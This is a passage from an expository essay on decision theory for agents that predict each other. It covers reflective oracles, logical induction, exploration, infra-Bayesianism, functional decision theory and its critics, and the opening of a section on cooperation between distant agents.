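which is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. She then asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and does whatever it answers. Other agents may be part of the world that E describes, and they may be making the same kind of query about her. Nobody has to simulate anybody.

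These agents follow CDT. To find u(a), an agent replaces its own output with a in the description of the world and leaves everyone else's program unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time, and their randomness comes from the oracle.

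These agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 are divided by 3 to fit the scale, and defecting is act 1, then defecting adds 1/3 whatever the other player does. E therefore returns 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, and the oracle has to answer 1. The theorem completely solves the problem of mutual prediction, but even the technician's two identical programs still defect, and each gets a payoff of 1 before scaling.

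This result comes from the choice of counterfactual, which someone has to make before consulting the oracle, and not from the oracle itself. If the description of the world replaced both twins' outputs at once, as it would under TDT, cooperating would be worth 2/3 and defecting 1/3, E would return 1 with probability 1/3, and both twins would cooperate. The oracle's predictions are equally good under either counterfactual.

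### The grain of truth

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents already know what game they are playing and which programs they face. Players who have to learn about each other encounter a different circularity.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium if each player acts optimally on her beliefs and initially assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. This second condition, known as the "grain of truth", is hard to meet because the others' strategies are best replies to their own beliefs about her. A suitable class of strategies therefore has to include the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

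*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. One member of the class never defects first. A player who believes her opponent is using a strategy from this class does best to cooperate until she thinks a defection is close and then defect for good, so her best reply is also in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If we add tit for tat to the class, the best reply may fall outside it.

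Until then, only toy classes like this one were known to work. Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a class that contains every computable strategy and also the optimal strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the class they face. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody running it can tell how close it has got.

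Players who don't know which game they are playing may never learn to play it well. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing her play. But each has a "dogmatic" prior, on which leaving her routine would probably mean getting nothing ever again, so neither tries another strategy and learns that it would do better.

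Thompson sampling keeps players from staying stuck in this way. The player draws one hypothesis at random from her current beliefs, follows the strategy that is best if that hypothesis is true, and after a while draws again. The random draws make her explore. If every player does this, the probability that any given player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 over time, for every ε above zero.

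Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom had co-written the 2016 paper, revisited this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They concluded that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games, had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one.

Wyeth and colleagues also had to explain why older impossibility proofs don't rule out their result. One proof, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, adds a tiny random amount to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equal in value to her, and after the random change they almost never are. So the players don't randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules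 out changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also complete the players' beliefs so that the two values are exactly equal.

These theorems show that play converges to an equilibrium. Cooperation can be part of that equilibrium, but only because defectors face retaliation in later rounds. The theorems also assume that players choose independently given the history of play, so an agent gains nothing from the similarity between her choice and her twin's. They also require endless rounds of observation, but two distant civilisations never observe each other.

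All the players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. I expect it suits distant agents about as badly as a common prior does.

Different oracles can correspond to different equilibria, so two agents with different oracles might play strategies from different equilibria.

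Wyeth and colleagues apply the same machinery to an agent called Self-AIXI, which is uncertain even about its own strategy and predicts its later actions the same way it predicts everything else. They point out that one published version of the formula fails to update on the action just taken, which would make the agent "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist", although the intended version is evidential. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also deals with embedded agents, which are part of the world they predict, and proposes a framework for several of them learning together.

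### Logical induction

Agents with access to a reflective oracle don't have to do the calculations themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues studied reasoners that do have to calculate, and that must assign probabilities before they finish. They treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market.

A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.75 one day, traders can buy or sell shares in it for 75 cents that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes what it has proved. A trader can be any strategy for placing orders in response to prices, provided a program can compute it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

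A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each possible labelling of statements as true or false. A labelling counts as possible if it fits what the prover has published so far, judged only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if, under these labellings, its losses stay within a fixed limit but its gains can grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

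Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. She risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then makes 50 cents a day with no risk. She exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep that price.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose the prover publishes "A or B" but can never prove either one alone. A trader who bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5. At least one of A and B is true under every remaining labelling, so her shares are worth at least $10.

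Traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. The reason can be seen with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price would trade at a profit whatever the price. If a trader's orders change continuously, and she buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there must be a price in between at which she doesn't trade.

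This is also the key to the main theorem, which states that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Roughly, the algorithm merges more and more traders into one "supertrader" as the days pass, and each day it looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

The criterion implies many other properties, each of which can be proved by describing a trader who would profit if it failed. For instance, the price of each statement must settle down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices are consistent probabilities, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement the prover can refute. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

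*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the logical induction criterion as a partial solution to that problem. A logical inductor is a natural candidate for the mathematical intuition M that UDT assumes, since it can assign probabilities to the possible outputs of a distant agent's program. Two civilisations with different logical inductors would eventually agree on the output of any program that halts.

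But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's guarantees about beliefs hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They also acknowledge that the algorithm is "not a decision-making algorithm", so an agent still has to turn its probabilities into a choice.

### Acts the agent almost never takes

The obvious way is to follow EDT and condition on one's own output. Suppose one of the technician's programs uses a logical inductor to decide whether to send the large prize, and wants to know what its twin will do if it sends. It calculates

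P(twin keeps | I send) = P(I send and twin keeps) / P(I send).

The inductor has nearly learned that the twins always match, so it gives the mismatch in the numerator a probability of only 0.001. If the program gives sending a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.002, which is about right. But if it gives sending a probability of 0.001 too, the result is 1. It then concludes that if it sent, its twin would certainly keep, so it keeps.

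The mistake then persists, because the program never sends and so gets no evidence of what would have happened. Traders can't correct it either, because a bet on what happens *if I send* is called off whenever the program keeps. The 5 and 10 problem has the same cause, as does the trouble with mutual cooperation as a dependency equilibrium, where the result depended entirely on beliefs about a defection that never occurs.

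One remedy is forced exploration, which makes the agent take every act now and then. If the program sends at least 5% of the time, an error of 0.001 in the numerator shifts the answer by at most 0.02, and the error shrinks as the inductor learns.

This gives accurate conditional probabilities, but possibly about the wrong thing. Suppose two twins repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, and each departs from her usual choice 5% of the time, at random and independently. If they usually cooperate, a twin who explores by defecting still meets a cooperator 95% of the time. She learns that cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 2.9, so she switches to defecting. If they usually defect, she learns that cooperating is worth 0.1 and defecting 1.1, so she keeps defecting. The twins end up defecting because an exploratory act gives no evidence about what the other twin has decided.

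If both twins got their random numbers from the same source, their actions would always match. Cooperating would then be worth 2 and defecting 1, so they would learn to cooperate. But it is odd for cooperation between distant agents to depend on a shared source of random numbers.

Exploration also fails in a variant of the troll bridge, a puzzle that Abram Demski wrote up for LessWrong. In this variant, the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses only because it is exploring. As before, staying is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10 and falling is worth −10. An agent that usually stays sees the bridge collapse every time it crosses, so it keeps staying. An agent that usually crosses explores only by staying, so the bridge holds every time it crosses, and it keeps crossing because it values crossing at 10. Both habits are stable, even though the agent that stays has accurate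 beliefs about what its crossings have led to.

Using probabilities also doesn't solve the original puzzle, where the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent. If the agent values crossing at −10 as soon as it finds a proof that crossing yields −10, the earlier argument from Löb's theorem still applies, and the agent stays, treating its own crossing as evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent.

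### Learning which choices pay

Another approach is for the agent to learn from experience which recommendations earn high rewards, instead of asking what would follow from an act. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer take this approach in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless sequence of different decision problems and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict the reward for taking it. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and whose recommendations earn them. An agent with limited computing power can meet this standard.

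Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between 20 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and predicts a payoff of 50 cents will overestimate the payoff, since the tickets pay about 10 cents on average. The agent learns to take the 20 cents without calculating any of the digits.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proved a folk theorem about the strategies such agents can converge to when they play games with each other. The theorem shows only that cooperation may occur. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a hypothesis might recommend defecting and promise a payoff of 3. The promise holds if one agent tests the hypothesis while the other cooperates, but it fails if both test it in the same rounds, because each then gets 1. As with the exploring twins, the outcome depends a good deal on whether the agents experiment at the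 same time.

James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied more ordinary learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). These reinforcement learners estimate the value of each act from the rewards they have received, and favour the acts with the highest estimates. The rewards may depend on the learner's policy (its probabilities of choosing each act) as well as on the act it chooses, as if someone had predicted the policy.

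They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is the best available, holding fixed the environment's response to that policy. Causal decision theorists had already proposed a similar test for single acts.

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box fails the test. If the predictor expects one box, the learner gets $1,000,000 for taking one and $1,001,000 when it experiments with taking both. It therefore takes both more often, and the predictor notices and stops putting the $1,000,000 in the box. Taking both then earns $1,000 and taking one earns nothing, so the learner keeps taking both. This result depends on the predictor responding to the learner's policy. If the predictor instead foresaw each individual act, including the experiments, the learner would learn to take one box.

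Bell and colleagues also showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments the learner never converges to any policy. Their theorem therefore only limits what these learners can converge to. In Newcomb's problem, it rules out one-boxing, which would earn them more.

Agents can cooperate more easily if they can see how alike they are. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues let each player choose a policy that responds to a single number measuring how much the two players' policies differ. Players see this number but not each other's code.

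In a simple example, each player chooses a cutoff between 0 and 1. Each then sees the distance between the two cutoffs plus noise, which is drawn independently for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. She cooperates if the total is no higher than her own cutoff. In the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, two players who both choose a cutoff of 1 always cooperate and get 2 each. The table shows what happens if one of them lowers her cutoff.

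| Her cutoff | She cooperates | The other cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| **0.8** | 60% | 80% | 2 |
| **0.5** | 0% | 50% | 2 |
| **0.2** | 0% | 20% | 1.4 |
| **0** | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A player can never gain by lowering her cutoff, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, if only just. Cutoffs of 0 for both players are also an equilibrium, in which both defect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved the general result that a suitable measure of difference allows the same cooperative outcomes as fully readable code.

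They also used simple methods to train neural networks, which learned to cooperate in this setting. Later experiments use language models that can read an opponent's program directly, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's open-source games of 2025. Neither kind of experiment covers agents with no contact, who would have to estimate their similarity themselves.

### Preparing for the worst case

Guarantees for a Bayesian learner usually require the truth to be among its hypotheses, which is hard to meet when the world contains agents as complicated as the learner. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced on LessWrong in 2020, relaxes this requirement by allowing incomplete hypotheses.

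An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set for that policy, and picks the policy that scores highest. For example, if the agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, she values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 40 cents.

This rule can handle Newcomb's problem with one addition. The agent's hypothesis includes both possible predictions, and she receives an imaginary infinite reward if her act contradicts the prediction. Kosoy and Appel call this reward Nirvana.

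| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both** | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is never wrong in the worst case, so the agent compares only the two outcomes that can happen and takes one box. She reaches the same answer as TDT without using a causal graph or logical counterfactuals.

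The device works only if the agent's actions can contradict a false prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Suppose also that her policy is to do so. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects her to take both boxes and leaves the large one empty. She never sees the million, so nothing she does contradicts the prediction, and the infinite reward does not rule this case out. Her policy is then worth at most $1,000, which is what always taking both boxes is worth.

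Adding a little noise fixes this. If the predictor has any chance of filling the box by accident, the agent could see the million and prove the prediction wrong, which would earn her an infinite reward. Even a small chance of that reward removes the bad case. Kosoy and Appel call the general condition pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what she would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

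By the same calculation, an infra-Bayesian agent cooperates with her twin, provided her hypothesis treats a mismatch between their choices as a contradiction. If her hypothesis instead allows her twin to do anything, the worst case is that he defects. Cooperating is then worth 0 and defecting 1, so she defects. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much reward a learner has to lose while learning which set of distributions describes her world. These limits concern a single learner's rewards and don't imply that two such learners will cooperate.

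## Functional decision theory and its critics, 2017 to 2026

Functional decision theory (FDT) combines the main ideas of TDT and UDT in one rule. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented it to academic philosophers as a rival to CDT and EDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A philosophy journal rejected their paper, but the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's defense of the same theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in 2020.

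Like TDT and UDT, FDT has the agent treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes FDT as choosing the output with the best effects, taking into account every place the algorithm runs.

### The formula and a worked case

The agent has beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and an observation x. She chooses the act a that maximises

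EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · u(Oᵢ).

Here "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a node and recalculating everything downstream of it. The node FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of her own decision procedure on those inputs. Her model therefore contains a node that refers to the model itself. This is harmless because she doesn't need to know the node's value in advance, and a standard theorem about computation shows how to build data structures that describe themselves.

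FDT takes from TDT the idea of setting a logical node instead of a physical act, but its treatment of observations is closer to UDT's. A CDT agent who sees x conditions her beliefs on x, whereas an FDT agent keeps P unchanged and uses x only to choose which node to set. The FDT agent therefore pays in the counterfactual mugging, where a TDT agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, like UDT1.1, but say the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper.

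FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent sees a full box.

| Response to a full box | Value under CDT and EDT | Value under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
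| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, because they can see that the million is there and taking both is worth $1,000 more. An FDT agent chooses what her decision procedure outputs when it sees that the large box is full. If the output is to leave the $1,000, she gets the million with probability 0.99, and otherwise finds the large box empty and takes the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If the output is to take both, she gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 with probability 0.99, for an average of $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million.

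Many people find it absurd to take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem but think the man in Parfit's hitchhiker should pay his driver. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, and suggest that the moral overtones of the rescue sway people's intuitions. They also note that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem, because if she couldn't see the money, she would take one box and expect to be rich.

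In another of their cases, FDT agrees with CDT against EDT. An honest predictor knows whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. If she follows EDT, she pays when the letter arrives, because paying proves that she has no termites. But if the probability of termites is p, a woman who would pay loses $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average, and one who would refuse loses only $1,000,000p. Noticing her own inclinations may help an EDT agent in the case of the harmless pleasure, but here she pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

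### What the formula leaves out

Like TDT, FDT takes its graph as given, and all of these results depend on that graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for a graph that includes the outputs of computations. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They wanted an operator that would compute the probabilities that follow from supposing any given logical sentence true, but they couldn't define one.

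In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the FDT paper, doubted that such suppositions make sense. He objected that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, a problem that UDT already faced. He also objected that an agent who stayed certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes would have incoherent probabilities. He therefore doubted the claim that an existing theorem, which derives expected utility from conditions on rational preference, extends to FDT.

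Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison helps less than it seems to, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be nearly certain what she will do and must still imagine doing otherwise.

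Schwarz asked why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related idea, that she imagine using a different function. They rejected it because she would still have to imagine every predictor of her *actual* function predicting something else. I think Schwarz's version works for a predictor who has examined her, since a different kind of person would have made a different impression. But it doesn't work for a distant twin, who would be the same whatever kind of person she was.

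Someone drawing the graph must also decide which physical things compute the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the example of two distant calculators, this time of different designs, which both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill changes the second calculator so that it puts a minus sign in front of positive answers and leaves it off negative ones. It therefore shows −7336. The calculator may work out the sum and then reverse the sign, or its makers may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case it computes exactly what the first one does. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is right. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, and therefore no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm.

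A defender of FDT can reply that the two calculators needn't run the same algorithm. Either way, we can work out one display from the other, and both depend on the sum. Dai had already allowed for procedures that return only part of the agent's output. But MacAskill also raises a harder version of the objection. With enough freedom in matching physical states to symbols, many processes count as running many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's function, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. To exclude such matches, FDT needs a rule about which descriptions are legitimate, and there is no agreed rule. Two civilisations with different biology and different machines would need such a rule to tell whether they reason alike.

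### Where the dependence begins

MacAskill also argued that FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because a predictor can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm. It might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or it might paint the $1,000 box the agent's favourite colour. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept taking both boxes in these cases, as Yudkowsky had already done for a prediction based on the agent's home town. MacAskill thinks this concedes too much, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is true of the evidential argument for taking one box, but less true of the argument from twins, which relies on the twins' shared reasoning.

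His charge of arbitrary discontinuity builds on this. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also causes there to be money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation, so the agent takes both boxes. Now suppose the condition works through another person, who sees that it will make the agent take one box and so puts the money in. FDT then seems to favour taking one box. We can imagine a long series of intermediate cases in which the other person understands less and less of what he is doing. Somewhere in that series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

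Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, which suggests a reply to the objection. Let d be the probability that the contents of the box depend on the agent's function, and suppose they are otherwise fixed. Taking one box then gains an expected $1,000,000d and loses $1,000, so the agent should take one box when d is above 0.001. The expected values change smoothly with d, and the choice flips at a threshold, as it does under EDT when a predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. The objection therefore works only if dependence is all or nothing. But FDT has no method for calculating d, so for now the reply rests on the hope that the missing theory will allow degrees of dependence.

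### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replied with a case of blackmail. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the man will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT he refuses to pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and avoiding blackmail is no longer one of his options.

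In the blackmail case, FDT favours refusing only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately who would pay. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges whether someone would pay with probability e. A man who would refuse then loses $1,000,000e on average, and one who would pay loses 1 − e dollars. Refusing is better only if e is below about one in a million, and at that accuracy hardly anyone who would refuse is ever blackmailed.

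A commenter on the review argued that the situations in which FDT agents do worse could never happen if prediction were perfect, and would be rare if it were nearly perfect. The commenter cited Soares's view that all deciding works by making bad outcomes contradictory. Schwarz replied that his cases are possible because they involve fallible predictors. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare the theories across decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. CDT usually does better on that test. He admitted that he couldn't prove it was the right test.

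Schwarz also described a case in which FDT agents don't do better even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells him to have them. The same commenter objected that if every ancestor reasoned this way, the first in the line would have had no reason to begin. This objection rules out the version of the case in which the father was certain to follow FDT, but not the version in which he only probably did. Schwarz could see no sense in which FDT agents do better in that second version.

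Schwarz also argues that someone designing a successful agent could keep CDT and change the agent's motives. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate, and a proud one will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never arises.

Both sides need to restrict which problems count as tests of a decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a later critique, describes a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader pointed out that someone could do this to the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which only what the agent does or would do matters, a restriction Yudkowsky had also used for TDT. Schwarz replies that causal theorists won't count even Newcomb's problem as fair,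 since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill gave a stark example of the conflict, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

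Under CDT and EDT she takes Right. Under FDT, if her function returned "Left" on this input, the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. If she values her life at L dollars, being disposed to take Left costs her L × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, while being disposed to take Right costs about $100. Left is therefore better under FDT unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

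MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of each act's outcome to choose the act with the best outcome. FDT's defenders reply that the odds were a trillion trillion to one that the agent would be better off, and that objecting to the outcome is like objecting to a good betting strategy because it sometimes loses.

They also argue that Guaranteed Payoffs has drawbacks. Suppose a good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she wins, the predictor pays her $2, but only if it predicts that she would pay $1 after losing. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay once she has lost, so the bet is worth nothing to her, while an agent who would pay expects to gain 50 cents.

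The case also doesn't specify what the simulation saw. The calculation above assumes that it saw a bomb and a note, as she does. If it saw an empty Left box, almost anyone in its place would have taken Left, so a real bomb means that the predictor made its rare mistake. The prediction then doesn't depend on what she would do on seeing a bomb, so even an FDT agent takes Right.

MacAskill thinks the disagreement arises because Yudkowsky and Soares don't distinguish between which act is right and which procedure an agent should have for choosing acts. A utilitarian, for example, judges acts by how much good they do, but may do more good by following simple rules than by calculating. Similarly, FDT might describe a good policy to have, while taking Right is still the correct act once the agent can see the bomb.

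Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division. They think the correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT, if she can, in cases that depend on predictions not yet made. Some causal theorists accept that consequence and see nothing irrational in it.

### Taking money from causal decision theorists

*Cheating Death in Damascus* is named after a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that they have an appointment the next day. Death has chosen the place by predicting, very reliably, where the man will be. The man can stay or pay to travel to Aleppo. Under CDT, the more he expects to be in a city, the worse that city looks. Under FDT, he assumes that Death will be in whichever city he chooses, so he stays and saves the fare.

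Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, turned a similar problem into a way to make money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box he buys contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so he pays $1 for a box worth 75 cents and loses 25 cents on average. Under EDT or FDT he buys nothing.

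A buyer who follows CDT will buy a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. He therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has chosen a box, he agrees with the seller that he has paid too much for it.

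A causal theorist could reply that this begs the question, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate an expected loss. So Oesterheld and Conitzer added a step that guarantees a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents, which he could have kept by refusing both offers.

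One causalist response is that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, but he would have to be completely unpredictable for this to work. If the seller is right only 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3, and CDT still favours buying a box that will be worth 94.5 cents on average. Computer programs already beat people at rock-paper-scissors by finding patterns in their play. The buyer could toss a coin, but the seller could empty both boxes whenever she sees him toss one.

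A causal theorist can also say that Monday's and Tuesday's choices needn't agree. She already accepts that it can be rational to commit to taking one box before a prediction and to take both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the prediction is made between those two choices, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

They suggest saving most of CDT by giving the buyer several probability distributions instead of one. In some, the first box is probably empty, and in others the second is. He judges each purchase by its worst case, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does, and buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so adds $1,000 under every distribution. A two-boxer can therefore escape the trap, though only by giving up orthodox CDT. The trap also doesn't favor FDT over EDT, since both avoid it.

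### Advice and design

A theory of logical dependence would settle some of these disputes. It would have to determine which calculators compute the same function and how strongly a crude prediction depends on the agent. It wouldn't settle the Bomb case, where both sides can agree on how each kind of agent usually fares and still disagree about whether that matters to someone looking at a bomb.

Abram Demski, who defends UDT with reservations, attributes disagreements of this second kind to different ideas of what a decision theory is for. It may give advice, recommending an act based on an agent's present beliefs and options. Or it may guide design, in which case we put a whole decision procedure into a problem and see how well it does on average. For the designer, a problem is a function that takes a procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function can check what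 the procedure would do in several situations, including ones that never occur, but it can't read the procedure's code. This rules out problems in which a government punishes people for the decision theory they follow.

Demski adds that the beliefs a problem gives an agent should match what happens when that agent faces it. Otherwise we would be blaming the agent for being misinformed. Problems in which a harmless pleasure is evidence of an illness often fail this test. If everyone follows CDT, everyone indulges, so indulging is no sign of illness. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same complaint in defense of EDT, whose followers would all abstain. Lewis would have objected to the requirement, because he wanted a theory that could also advise people who don't know themselves well.

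Whether Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes meets the requirement depends on how strict the requirement is. The looser version lets the predictor consider what the agent would do if she saw $1 million, even when the money isn't there. The stricter version also requires the agent's beliefs in that imagined situation to be accurate, so she must allow that she may exist only in the predictor's imagination. Demski prefers the looser version because it covers more problems. If we judge procedures by their average results, the agent should leave the $1,000 and pay in the counterfactual mugging, as UDT recommends.

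Someone who regards decision theory as advice can accept all of this and say that it answers a different question. Demski resists that compromise because he thinks an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set some of them against others. But he allows that an agent may care only about the world she is actually in, in which case she can reasonably refuse the mugger.

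He also concedes that, although the design view identifies the best procedure for each problem, UDT needs a prior to find it. The problem doesn't supply that prior to the procedure, so someone has to build it in, and no single UDT procedure is best for every problem. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs, along with causal information in the case of CDT. UDT's supporters still haven't settled what the prior should contain, including which mathematical truths it should already take into account.

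## Bargaining between agents who never meet, 2017 to 2023

Two distant agents may both believe that their choices are linked and still not know what to do for each other. They can't negotiate, so each must work out the terms alone and hope the other arrives at the same ones. Most research on this problem concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where the bargain is a compromise among the values of agents across the universe.

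### From twenty letters to a large universe

Oesterheld based his argument for ECL on a variant of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must reply C or D. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and replying D gives the person who replies $5. Everyone gets $38 if all reply C and $5 if all reply D, but each person gets $5 more by replying D than by replying C, whatever the others do.

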